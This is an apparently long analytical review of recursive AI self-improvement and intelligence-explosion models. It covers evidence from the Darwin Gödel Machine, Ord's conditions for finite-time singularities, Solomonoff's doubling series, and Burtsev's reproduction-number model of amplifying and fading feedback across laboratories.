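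The survey then distinguishes two kinds of loop. *Bounded self-refinement* improves a system against a fixed external evaluator. *Open-ended* recursive self-improvement has no such evaluator and also changes the criteria or mechanisms of improvement. Chen and colleagues conclude that bounded self-refinement is "an engineering success", while the open-ended kind remains limited by its need for outside evidence, by computing power and by the difficulty of judging what research is worth doing. They suggest that mature systems may come to resemble a growing collection of tested procedures attached to a model whose own ability rises much more slowly.

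This conclusion is less damaging to the singularity argument than it first appears, because "bounded" here describes the evaluator and doesn't limit ability. Chen and colleagues say that a loop with a proof checker can run indefinitely without accepting a false improvement. A machine like Good's, however far it surpassed people, would also count as bounded if it tested each new design against a fixed set of real problems. "Open-ended" causes similar confusion, because Zhang, Hu and their colleagues use it to describe their varied archive, even though their tests were fixed.

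Work published since July 2026 has mostly supported the survey, though the two kinds are getting harder to tell apart. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), from September, describes two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and credits them with gains in several domains. The survey covers the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang explain that this happens in stages so that the measure of success doesn't shift too quickly. These systems can change parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed.

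However, a system that can edit its improvement procedure doesn't necessarily get better at making improvements. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey from November 2026, points out that a series of better agents doesn't prove that the ability to produce further improvements has grown, and that the process behind them may still follow a fixed strategy. A test would give early and late versions the same starting agent and budget, then compare how much each could improve that agent. The comparison in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment comes fairly close to this test.

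The published papers may also miss the most advanced systems. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know only what AI companies choose to publish about their own self-improvement loops. In November 2026, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement with much of the recent progress of the company's Gemini 4 models. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he did not claim the loop runs on its own. The survey's conclusion therefore still holds for published systems but is much less certain for loops inside the companies.

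### Why the gains level off

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang find that most autonomous self-improvement loops level off quickly. Almost all of these loops keep the language model or the rules of improvement fixed, so they may level off because of those fixed parts rather than because self-improvement itself is soon exhausted.

The best evidence comes from a further test of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The researchers took the original harness and the best evolved one and ran both with other language models. The scores are percentages on SWE-bench Verified:

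| Language model | Original harness | Evolved harness | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used during evolution) | 20.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 | 40.5 |

The evolved harness raised Claude 3.7's score four times as much as it raised o3-mini's. Replacing Claude 3.5 with Claude 3.7 raised the evolved agent's score by 9.5 points without further self-modification, although Claude 3.7 did no better than Claude 3.5 in the original harness. With 200 tasks, a 9.5-point difference is about twice what chance would typically produce, so its exact size is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that the frozen model was limiting what the self-improvement loop could achieve. Zhang, Hu and their colleagues agree that their system is "inherently limited" by the underlying model.

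Other systems show the same dependence. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that SICA's harness did not improve on the bare model on difficult mathematics and science questions, where scores stayed at about 76 percent. A better editing tool helps little with a problem the model has to solve by reasoning. Chen and colleagues cite a test in which written instructions for carrying out tasks raised an agent's success rate by 16.2 percentage points when people wrote them, while instructions written by language models produced no measurable improvement.

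Parts of the system other than the model can also limit improvement. Chen and colleagues also describe LEVI, a system which shows that a better search method can substitute for a larger language model in AlphaEvolve-style work. Of the 34 ways they describe of using more computing power on answers, one levelled off early, while the gains from having several agents work together persisted. The best gain was 7.1 points, and it took about 20 times the usual computing power. Where a loop levels off therefore depends partly on how people built it. It can also depend on the test, since an agent that scores 93.3 percent on Polyglot has less than seven points left to gain.

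A simple calculation shows how much a frozen part can matter. Suppose a model has ability M, and the quality of its harness, H, can rise only as high as M. M starts at 1 and H at 0.4, and each round raises H by half the gap between them. In one version M never changes, while in the other each round also raises M by a tenth of H, because a better agent helps train a slightly better model.

| Rounds | H if the model is frozen | H if the model also improves |
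|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.81 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 4.1 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 48 |

In this calculation, the harness almost stops improving after five rounds if the model is frozen, but if the model is improved too, growth settles at about 8.5 percent a round and never stops. Someone who had studied only the frozen-model version could not have predicted this. But the calculation assumes that improving the model never gets harder, and if it does, growth could level off in the second version too. The plateaus seen so far are therefore weak evidence that a fuller loop would stall, and no evidence that it would keep going.

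To find out which part is responsible, researchers could run a loop until it stops improving and then let the fixed parts change, one at a time. If progress resumed when the model began to change, the model was the limit. If progress stayed flat with every part free to change, the problem would lie in the loop itself or in the difficulty of the task. Zhang, Hu and their colleagues considered letting their system retrain its own model but left this for later because of the computing power it would take. Retraining could let the system improve further, but it would also make each generation much slower. Their system produced a new agent about every four hours on average, while A-Evolve-Training needed several weeks for four rounds.

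## Growth faster than exponential that never reaches infinity

The usual growth equation, dA/dt = kA^r, treats feedback as continuous, with each improvement immediately contributing to the next. In that equation, growth faster than exponential always ends in a finite-time singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. If each cycle of improvement takes some minimum time, growth can keep accelerating while A remains finite at every date.

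### The test for a singularity

Ord first replaces the power kA^r with an arbitrary function:

dA/dt = f(A)

When ability rises at speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the date at which A becomes infinite:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

There is a finite-time singularity if this integral is finite and f(A) stays above zero, so that A never stops growing. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the integral is 1, as in the earlier example with r = 2. If f(A) = A instead, the time needed to reach a level is the logarithm of that level. Logarithms have no upper limit, so exponential growth never reaches infinity.

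The function f(A) = A log A lies between these two. Its percentage growth rate, log A, keeps rising, so growth is faster than exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log log A, which also has no upper limit, though it rises very slowly. The solution is A(t) = A₀^(e^t), a double exponential, in which the logarithm of A grows exponentially. The table compares four functions, all starting from A = e (about 2.72) to keep the arithmetic simple.

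| f(A) | Time to reach a million | Time to reach 10^100 | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.8 | 229 | never |
| A log A | 2.6 | 5.4 | never |
| A (log A)² | 0.93 | 0.996 | 1 |
| A² | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Squaring the logarithm is enough to bring the singularity back. The roboticist Hans Moravec found this boundary by trial and error. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, let people and computers produce knowledge together and made computing power depend on the amount of knowledge. Growth was exponential if computing power rose in proportion to knowledge, but there was a singularity if it rose as the square of knowledge. He was surprised to find the change within a range he had expected to be well-behaved. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, got a double exponential by multiplying x by 1 + log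 x. Further factors, built from logarithms of logarithms, gave a triple and then a quadruple exponential, still without a singularity. Raising the last factor to any power above 1 produced one.

Ord suggests how A log A might arise. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because researchers benefit slightly from one another's work. Total progress is then proportional to A log A. Kurzweil had defended the same form in 2003, partly because it never reaches infinity. But Ord admits that the range of such functions is narrow, and that growth would fall outside it if ideas became even a little harder to find. Growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity is therefore something of a special case in continuous models.

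### When each improvement takes time

Actual improvements arrive in steps, because someone has to train the new model or manufacture the new chip before it can help with the next one. Ord therefore counts trips around the loop. If A_n is ability after n trips, then

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

With f(A) = A² and a starting ability of 1, the first five trips raise ability to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. After ten trips it has 209 digits. The continuous equation with the same f reaches infinity after one unit of time, but here A is finite after any finite number of trips, even with a steeper f, because a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity.

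To turn trips into dates, Ord adds the generation time T_n, the time that the nth trip takes. He then proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
2. The gains in A from all the trips add up to infinity.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many trips finish before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite total, A can never exceed its starting level plus that total. If the times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many trips finish by a finite date, and together they raise A past every finite level.

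The first condition requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that their total stays finite. If they are a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, a thousand generations take 7.5 years and a million take 14.4, and the total grows without limit. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, infinitely many generations fit into about 101 years. Exceeding one condition by a wide margin can't make up for narrowly missing the other.

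Ord makes this point with two loops. In the first, the nth trip takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second has a singularity. But if both start at A = 1, the first loop passes 10^600 in just over two years, when the second has added about 2. Even in year 99, less than two years before it reaches infinity, the second loop has added only about 415. Whether growth ends in a singularity is therefore a poor guide to its speed over any period that people care about.

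Generation time is also different from *doubling time*, the usual measure of speed. A loop that doubles ability every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds. If each trip around the loop takes a year but multiplies ability by more than the last one did, the doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays the same. This loop grows faster than any exponential, but it has no singularity.

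The result doesn't require progress to come in whole steps. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models continuous progress and assumes that new software can start doing research only after a fixed delay. If the delay is three months, the AI labour available over the next three months depends only on software that already exists. That labour is finite, so progress over those months is finite too, and the same reasoning applies to every later three-month period. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) also finds that a delay limits how fast gains can amplify. The proof by Li and colleagues assumes that all the feedback is delayed, so it would not cover a system in which some of it was instantaneous.

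Growth is still fast with a delay. Li and colleagues use illustrative values that give a returns exponent of 1.39. If progress starts at one doubling every 4.5 months and there is no delay, software reaches infinity in about 17 months. With a three-month delay it never does, but in the long run log A doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, software that had become a thousand times better would be a million times better 6.4 months later, and a trillion times better 6.4 months after that.

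### Solomonoff's doublings

Ord's main example is a series from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff that Yudkowsky and Chalmers also used. People double computing speed every two years until AI researchers running on those computers take over the work. The doublings then take 2, 1, 1/2 years and so on, which adds up to four years.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings take 2, 1, 1/2 and 1/4 years, as before, but each later one also takes 1/4 year. Speed has risen 32-fold by year 4 and 512-fold by year 5. The table shows how the outcome changes with the minimum doubling time.

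| Shortest possible doubling | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 4 | infinite | | |
| One month | 4 | 64 | about 262,000 | about 1.1 billion |
| Three months | 4 | 32 | 512 | 8,192 |
| One year | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Two years (no speed-up) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

All the floors rule out the singularity, but with a floor of one month, growth is still fast enough that most people would call it an explosion. With a floor of one year, growth becomes steady doubling at twice the old pace. Judging how dangerous such a loop would be therefore requires estimating the floor, since knowing only that one exists is of very little help.

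Solomonoff's original model was more cautious than Ord's version. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff 1985) assumes an annual budget for buying machines that do the work of computer scientists. With only the human scientists working, the cost of computing halves every four years. As machines join them, the rate of decline rises in proportion to the total size of the community. If each year's budget could buy machines equivalent to a tenth of the human community at starting prices, the community becomes infinite after about 11 years. Solomonoff roughly estimated that computing would be cheap enough for this process to start in about 2025.

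Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity his equations predicted. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down, and that "infinity is a bit high", but he thought the community could very likely grow at least 100-fold in those 11 years. In his equations, the hundredfold point comes only about six weeks before infinity, when the cost of computing would be halving every two weeks, much faster than anyone could design a chip and put it into production. If costs can't halve in less than three months, his equations stop applying when the community is only 16 times its original size. It could still grow 100-fold, but that would take longer than he calculated.

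Ord discusses a more recent version by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in which AI systems find ways to train their successors faster. This doesn't require building a chip factory, so generation times could fall a long way. Ord still expects training time to reach a minimum, and Eth and Davidson don't suggest that the improvements could go on forever.

### Ceilings, speed limits and phases

An explosion can be limited by ceilings on how high ability can go and by limits on how quickly it can rise. Ord lists several ceilings, which could be at very different heights. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Another is set by resources. Our solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, so an intelligence that needed more than one star's energy would have to wait for slow expansion into space. The best possible silicon chip might be far below what physics allows, and the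 best possible neural network might be far worse than some other kind of program on the same computer. Training data could also set a ceiling, because they contain little about some subjects, especially skills that people can't put into words. An explosion might stall before any of these points because of flaws in the AI that started it, or because the system became too large and complicated to improve.

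Some of these ceilings could rise. A new type of chip would raise the hardware ceiling, and robots could collect data that nobody has written down. An explosion that stopped at one of the lower ceilings might therefore restart, but only after slow physical work that the loop had not needed before.

A limit on the speed of improvement changes the form of growth but doesn't stop it. Growth eventually becomes linear if ability can rise by at most a fixed amount each month, or exponential if it can rise by at most a fixed percentage. Ord thinks a minimum generation time is a particularly likely cause of such a limit. Some loops take decades, such as replacing the machines that print today's chips. Improving training methods takes months, and rewriting an agent's harness can take seconds. But the fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so he expects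 them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower parts change too. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which improved its harness while its language model stayed the same, is consistent with this.

Ord combines the two kinds of limit to sketch an explosion in four phases. At first, progress is exponential, at a speed set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. When generation times can't fall any further, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. In the last phase, ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

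Suppose each generation raises ability by 10 percent. The first takes a year, and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last, down to a minimum of a month. Without that minimum, infinitely many generations would fit into ten years, but with it the accelerating phase ends after about nine years and two months, when ability is roughly ten times its starting level. After that, ability more than triples every year. If growth instead slowed logistically toward a ceiling of 1,000 times the starting level, ability would reach half that ceiling in about four more years, and its percentage growth rate would by then have halved.

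In this example, most of the gain comes after acceleration has ended. This is a problem both for critics who treat the end of acceleration as the end of the explosion and for advocates who assume that a large rise in ability needs a growth rate that keeps rising forever. However, Ord's phases are a scenario, and he has no measurements of where the floor or the ceiling would be. He also assumes that each trip improves ability by a constant factor. If the gains shrank as research got harder, the machine-speed phase could be short or might not be exponential at all.

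### Which quantity goes to infinity

This leaves open what A measures. Ord points out that people disagree about what intelligence is. Chollet, for example, defines it by how efficiently a system learns new skills rather than how many it has. People who agree on which of two systems is more intelligent might still disagree about what numbers to assign them. The progress of chess programs, for example, looks steady in Elo ratings but exponential in odds of winning.

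Changing the scale used to measure progress can remove super-exponential growth, but it usually can't remove a singularity. If a measure A grows as a double exponential, log A grows as an ordinary exponential, so two people measuring the same progress could disagree about whether its percentage growth rate was rising. But if A goes to infinity at some date, log A goes to infinity on the same date. Ord calls two measures *similar* when neither can grow without limit unless the other does, and if one of two similar measures has a singularity, so does the other. Whether growth belongs in his middle category, faster than exponential but never reaching infinity, therefore depends partly on the choice of scale.

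Measures that are not similar can also differ on whether growth reaches infinity, and some can reach it without anything remarkable happening. Suppose an AI system's error rate on a set of tasks falls by one percentage point a month, from 4 percent to zero. The average number of tasks per error rises from 25 to 33, 50 and 100, and then becomes infinite. On a graph this looks like an explosion, although the system's accuracy has only risen from 96 to 100 percent. Ord compares this to Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, which contained an infinity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from his choice of coordinates.

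This matters in practice because METR's *time horizon*, a popular measure of AI progress, is similar in some ways. It rates an AI system by how long a person would need to do the tasks the system can complete. Ord notes that an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still learn slowly, lack creativity or use far more computing power than a later system would need. A singularity in computing efficiency could be limited in a similar way, since unlimited computing power might not help much in fields where nobody has a clear way to score the answers.

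Ord doesn't think such harmless infinities would drive an explosion. A time horizon measures duration, so a long one doesn't imply that the next generation will arrive sooner. But these infinities do show that the usual objection, that nothing real can become infinite, is too hasty. This does little to help the singularity argument, though, because the measures that can most easily become infinite are narrow.

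### What a finite stretch of growth can reveal

In the power-law equation, growth reaches a singularity if the returns exponent is above 1, but not if it is below 1. Ord warns that measuring the exponent can show whether a singularity will occur only if the equation is right at every level of ability, including levels that nobody has reached. Both of his tests, the integral for continuous growth and the two sums for growth in steps, cover the entire path to infinity, so a finite stretch of data can't determine the result of either.

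It is easy to construct cases where the measured exponent would wrongly suggest a singularity. When f(A) = A log A, the exponent measured at level A is 1 + 1/log A, which is 1.2 when A is about 150 and 1.1 when A is about 22,000. The exponent is above 1 at every level that anyone could test, but there is no singularity.

An observer can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose the speed of progress is √A until A reaches 100, and after that it rises as the square of A. Starting from 1, A takes 18 units of time to reach 100. An observer during that time would measure an exponent of 0.5 and conclude that progress was fizzling out, but A would become infinite 10 units after reaching 100.

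Rising growth rates do not prove that there will be a singularity either. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence, A, that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the pattern continued, A would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would be about 1,300 times its starting level after a year and about three trillion times after two, but it would be finite at every date.

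Even under ideal conditions, acceleration is hard to detect early. Li and colleagues consider an observer who sees every improvement arrive, knows the starting rate, and knows exactly how much each improvement would speed up the next if progress were accelerating. If each improvement doubles ability and the returns exponent is 1.39, their formula implies that the observer needs about eight improvements to tell acceleration from steady exponential growth with a 5 percent risk of error. By then, nearly nine-tenths of the expected time to the singularity has passed. If the observer doesn't know how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number of improvements is enough, because the acceleration could always be too weak to detect in that number.

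Ord still counts an exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and an exponent below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also look at how the exponent is changing and how far generation times could fall, and he suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times. This is sensible because a company knows how long its training runs take, whereas any exponent it calculates depends on a disputed measure of ability. A minimum generation time would rule out a singularity, but we still wouldn't know how much each generation could gain.

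The published replies so far are mostly short comments from readers of the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. One reader argued that physics sets a lower limit, since no generation could be shorter than the Planck time, about 10^-43 seconds. The same reader called this limit extremely weak. In Solomonoff's series, the doubling time would have to halve about 170 times to reach it, so the argument rules out literal infinity but hardly anything else.

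Another reader suggested replacing Ord's single line of successors with a population of models that compete for computing time, split into lineages and recombine. Such a population might grow faster and level off later than any single lineage, because some lineages would have higher ceilings than others. The reader accepted that this might not produce a singularity. Ord's reasoning suggests it would not, as long as every lineage needs some minimum time per generation and each generation adds finitely many models with finite gains.

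The bluntest reply was that the distinction stops mattering long before infinity, once AI is too far ahead for people to follow. The example of the two loops with very different speeds supports this reply, since the loop without a singularity was by far the more alarming. Ord partly agrees, writing that a constant tenfold speed-up could already make AI research dangerously fast without changing the shape of the curve.

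## Amplification that lasts for a while and then stops

An explosion that speeds up and later levels off, like the one in Ord's four phases, needs something to start the acceleration and something to end it. Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, from September 2026, models both. In this model, AI helps more with research as its ability rises, but research also gets harder. Feedback amplifies only while the first effect outweighs the second, and that period may cover only a short part of the rise to the ceiling.

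### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. The outbreak grows while this number is above 1 and shrinks once enough people are immune. Burtsev defines a similar number for AI research:

reproduction number = gain × closure / hardening

The *gain* is how much a small rise in AI ability would speed up research if all of the benefit reached the next system. *Closure* is the fraction that does reach it. An AI's good idea improves the next system only after someone has tested it and used it in training, and some ideas never get that far. *Hardening* is how much the same rise in ability slows research because the easier improvements have already been made.

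Suppose two laboratories are identical, except that one has slightly more capable AI. That laboratory's lead grows if the reproduction number is above 1 and shrinks if the number is below 1. Ability keeps rising in both cases, whereas in an epidemic a number below 1 means the outbreak is ending.

Burtsev measures ability, x, on a scale from 0 (the level in 2026) to a ceiling at 1. Without feedback, it rises at the speed

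dx/dt = c(1 − x)^β

Here c is the starting speed and β, the hardening exponent, determines how quickly research gets harder. If β is 2, progress at an ability of 0.5 is a quarter as fast as at the start. Feedback multiplies the speed by AI's total boost to research so far. The boost takes effect half a year late because a new ability takes time to affect research.

### Weak feedback, step by step

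In Burtsev's example of weak feedback, the gain is 3 and β is 2. Closure follows the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−kx)), where x is ability and the steepness k is 10, so half of the benefit gets through at the start and nearly all of it when ability reaches 0.5. The table shows how a further 0.01 rise in ability affects the speed of research.

| Ability | Closure | Speed-up from feedback | Slow-down from hardening | Reproduction number |
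|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | almost 100% | 3.0% | 10.0% | 0.30 |

The number rises above 1 at an ability of about 0.11 and falls back below it at about 0.30. It rises at first because more of the benefit gets through. But closure can't exceed 100 percent, while hardening gets steeper all the way to the ceiling, so the number eventually has to fall.

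The amplification is slight. If we ignore the half-year delay, the speed of progress rises by less than 2 percent between abilities of 0.11 and 0.30. But even outside that range, the feedback offsets most of the hardening. At an ability of 0.5, progress still runs at 91 percent of its starting speed, compared with 25 percent without feedback.

The reproduction number is therefore a local condition. It compares two effects at one level of ability, so its value at an ability of 0.5 cannot be inferred from a value of 1.06 at 0.2. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same distinction by counting an acceleration as an explosion only if the growth rate keeps rising however far the technology advances.

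Feedback can also fade because AI improves only part of the work, which leaves the kind of bottleneck Thorstad described. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration that ends this way a "growth spurt". Some processes also have low ceilings. For example, code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. In both cases, a new spurt could start if AI learned to improve the parts that were limiting progress.

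### The same ceiling at very different speeds

Burtsev compares four strengths of feedback with a case that has none. All five cases have the same ceiling and differ only in gain. He counts an ability of 0.5 as artificial general intelligence and 0.8 as superintelligence. These thresholds and the years are illustrative, and he does not offer the years as forecasts.

| Scenario | Gain | Amplifies when ability is | Years to 0.5 | Years to 0.8 | Years between |
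|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | never | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Feedback that never amplifies | 0.5 | never | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weak amplification | 3 | 0.11 to 0.30 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Temporary takeoff | 6 | 0 to 0.67 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Strong amplification | 15 | 0 to 0.87 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

So even with a ceiling, the step from human-level AI to superintelligence could take 72 years, or it could take less than six months. Critics who infer from saturation that there will be no explosion would need another argument to rule out the bottom rows.

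In the second row, the reproduction number never exceeds about 0.18, yet feedback still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. This also makes it harder to treat a reproduction number of 1 as the point where danger begins. In the weak case, amplification ends well before the first threshold, and most of the time saved comes later.

Nothing dramatic happens when the number first passes 1. With a gain of 2.8, it peaks at 0.99 and the loop never amplifies, while a gain of 3 takes it above 1. Yet the two loops behave similarly. Solving the equation without the delay gives 12.8 years between the thresholds for a gain of 2.8 and 11.4 years for a gain of 3. It is therefore more useful to know how strong the feedback is and how long it lasts than only whether the loop amplifies.

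### Speed, amplification and delay

Progress can be fast without any amplification. In the case with no feedback, the reproduction number is zero throughout, but if ten times as much research effort made c ten times as large, moving between the thresholds would take 7.2 years, less than in the weak case in the table. Progress can also be slow in a loop with a reproduction number of 2 if the underlying research is slow enough, because c sets the pace at which ability changes but cancels out of the ratio. The speed of progress alone therefore doesn't prove whether AI is amplifying its own improvement.

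Early on, even strong amplification looks much like growth without feedback. After two years, ability is about 0.09 in the strongest scenario and 0.08 with no feedback. Ability in the strongest scenario reaches 0.5 two and a half years later.

As in Ord's model, the delay limits the speed of amplification. In Burtsev's equation, the most a small lead can do in each half-year delay is multiply by the reproduction number, however fast the research is. With a reproduction number of 1.06, a lead would need at least six years to double. In the weak case it grows much more slowly, because the research is also slow.

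The half-year delay matters most when feedback is strong. In the strongest loop, going from 0.5 to 0.8 would take about five days without the delay and more than five months with it, or about 30 times as long. Five months would still leave governments and companies very little time to respond. When feedback is weak, the delay adds only about 4 percent to the time.

### When a new paradigm restarts the loop

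Burtsev describes the ceiling as specific to one research paradigm. A new architecture or training method could raise it, which would leave more room for improvement and make research easier again.

Suppose the weak loop has reached an ability of 0.5, where its reproduction number is 0.75. A breakthrough that raised the ceiling from 1 to 1.1 would increase the reproduction number to 0.89, still too low for amplification. Raising the ceiling to 1.5 would increase the reproduction number to 1.49, and amplification would resume at once and continue until ability reached about 0.83. This second episode would be stronger than the first because almost all of AI's benefit already reaches the next system.

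That last step assumes closure carries over, since in the model it depends only on ability, but it might not carry over in a real change of paradigm. If researchers had spent years building AI tools around one kind of model, the tools might be much less useful for another, and closure would fall as the ceiling rose.

Ord expected a stalled explosion to need slow physical work before it could restart, but in Burtsev's model a good enough idea can restart it. Nobody knows how long such an idea would take to find. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) distinguishes gradual evolutions of the current paradigm, such as letting models keep learning after training, from true shifts to new architectures or methods. According to the paper, shifts will probably happen mainly when researchers hit a ceiling with the old approach, and their effects are almost impossible to predict. A loop could therefore stall for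 a year or for decades between episodes.

There is some evidence that AI research has gone in waves. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.2 million computer science papers published from 1990 to 2025. They counted a noun in the abstracts as an idea if it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and counted the idea as dead after three years in which it failed this test. The number of active ideas followed S-shaped curves, and the ceiling rose after each of two breakthroughs: the image-recognition program AlexNet in 2012 and the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in 2017.

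So far this resembles Burtsev's picture. But the number of ideas then fell below the ceiling instead of settling there, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. Lu and colleagues see the same downturn starting after large language models arrived in 2022, although they say the period is too short to be sure. They attribute the downturns to bigger successes attracting more researchers to a single approach. Of the roughly 919,000 changes of field they identified, 54 percent were moves into AI. This concentration leaves fewer neglected ideas that someone could combine into the next paradigm.

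If they are right, breakthroughs raise the present ceiling but make the next breakthrough harder to find. Burtsev's model doesn't include this effect, and new paradigms simply arrive. AI researchers might make the problem worse if many copies of one model pursue similar ideas, but they might also reduce it, since a company could assign thousands of them to unpopular approaches that no ambitious person would choose.

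Counting nouns is a rough way to measure ideas, though. A word can disappear because the vocabulary has changed, and a field can make great progress with few ideas. AI systems became far more capable after 2017, during the same years in which Lu and colleagues found the steepest exhaustion. Their result concerns the supply of new paradigms and doesn't show that AI ability is levelling off.

### Several laboratories at once

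Improvements also spread between laboratories through published papers, products and people who change jobs. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can amplify together even when none of them does so alone.

Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8. On its own, each would lose a fifth of any extra improvement on every trip around the loop, leaving about 11 percent after ten trips. But if each improvement also produces 0.3 of an improvement at the other laboratory, and both start with one unit, each has 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 units after one trip and about 2.6 after ten.

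The sharing has to go both ways. If the first laboratory shares everything and the second shares nothing, improvement at the first fades as before. The second laboratory's one unit rises to 1.12 after two trips but is down to about half a unit after ten.

For larger groups, Burtsev puts the numbers in a matrix. The diagonal entries are each laboratory's own reproduction number, and the off-diagonal entries show how much each laboratory contributes to the others. The network's reproduction number is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is the factor by which improvement across the whole group eventually grows or shrinks per trip. Cunningham and colleagues apply a similar test to loops that run through algorithms, computing power and data.

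Burtsev then compares three imaginary worlds:

| World | Research effort | Delay | Years to 0.5 | Years to 0.8 | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.5 |

The leading closed laboratory starts with a reproduction number of exactly 1, and it and its rivals share little. All three members of the open ecosystem start below 1 but share a lot, and they reach superintelligence first despite putting less effort into research. In the third scenario, rival blocs work harder and share unevenly, so they reach human-level AI first but then lose their advantage.

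This comparison shows that watching each laboratory separately could miss the start of amplification. A regulator could find a number below 1 at every company even though the industry as a whole amplifies. The comparison can't show that openness is faster in general, because Burtsev changed the effort, the delay and the amount of sharing all at once, and chose every value himself.

How much the real industry shares is uncertain. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that a meaningful part of efficiency gains is specific to particular developers, so advances may spread more slowly than people often assume. In the example with two laboratories, cutting the contribution from 0.3 to 0.1 would reduce the network's number to 0.9 and end the amplification. But a company that keeps its methods secret may also get more out of them, so secrecy doesn't necessarily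 make amplification across the whole industry less likely.

### How much the model can establish

Three of the most important quantities, the gain, the steepness of closure and the hardening exponent, have not been measured directly. Burtsev says that existing evidence does not pin them down and that he picked their values to produce different kinds of behaviour. The half-year delay is only a plausible figure. The result for the weak case is especially sensitive to the chosen values. Its number would never reach 1 if the gain were 6 percent lower, or if β were 2.12 instead of 2.

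Burtsev bases his dates on surveys of experts, assuming that AI would reach the human level in 2050 without feedback. In one survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. In another, of 205 experts, the median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2039 to 2065. But these experts were predicting the actual future, in which AI helps with research. If they took that help into account, Burtsev counts some of it twice, and AI reaches the human level too early in his other scenarios. This double counting would affect the years more than the ratios between the scenarios.

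The fixed ceiling is also an assumption, and it guarantees that amplification will end. Ability can't pass 1 in any scenario, and hardening grows without limit as ability approaches 1, so hardening eventually outweighs any finite gain. Someone who doubts that research hardens in this way has no new reason to change their mind. Burtsev accepts this, and warns against reading the result as evidence for one final ceiling on capability.

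Whether a loop amplifies depends on the scale used to measure ability. Suppose we replace x with A = x/(1 − x), which is 1 at the first threshold, 4 at the second, and infinite at the ceiling. Without feedback, A rises by the same amount every year. With any feedback, even the gain of 0.5 that "never amplifies", A rises faster and faster, so small leads always grow on this scale. In the weak case, the speed at which A rises climbs towards about 16 times its starting value. The history and the dates of the two thresholds are the same as before, but ability now has no finite ceiling and amplification never ends. A measured reproduction number would therefore mean little without an argument for the scale used. The times between thresholds don't depend on the scale, provided people can agree on what the thresholds are.

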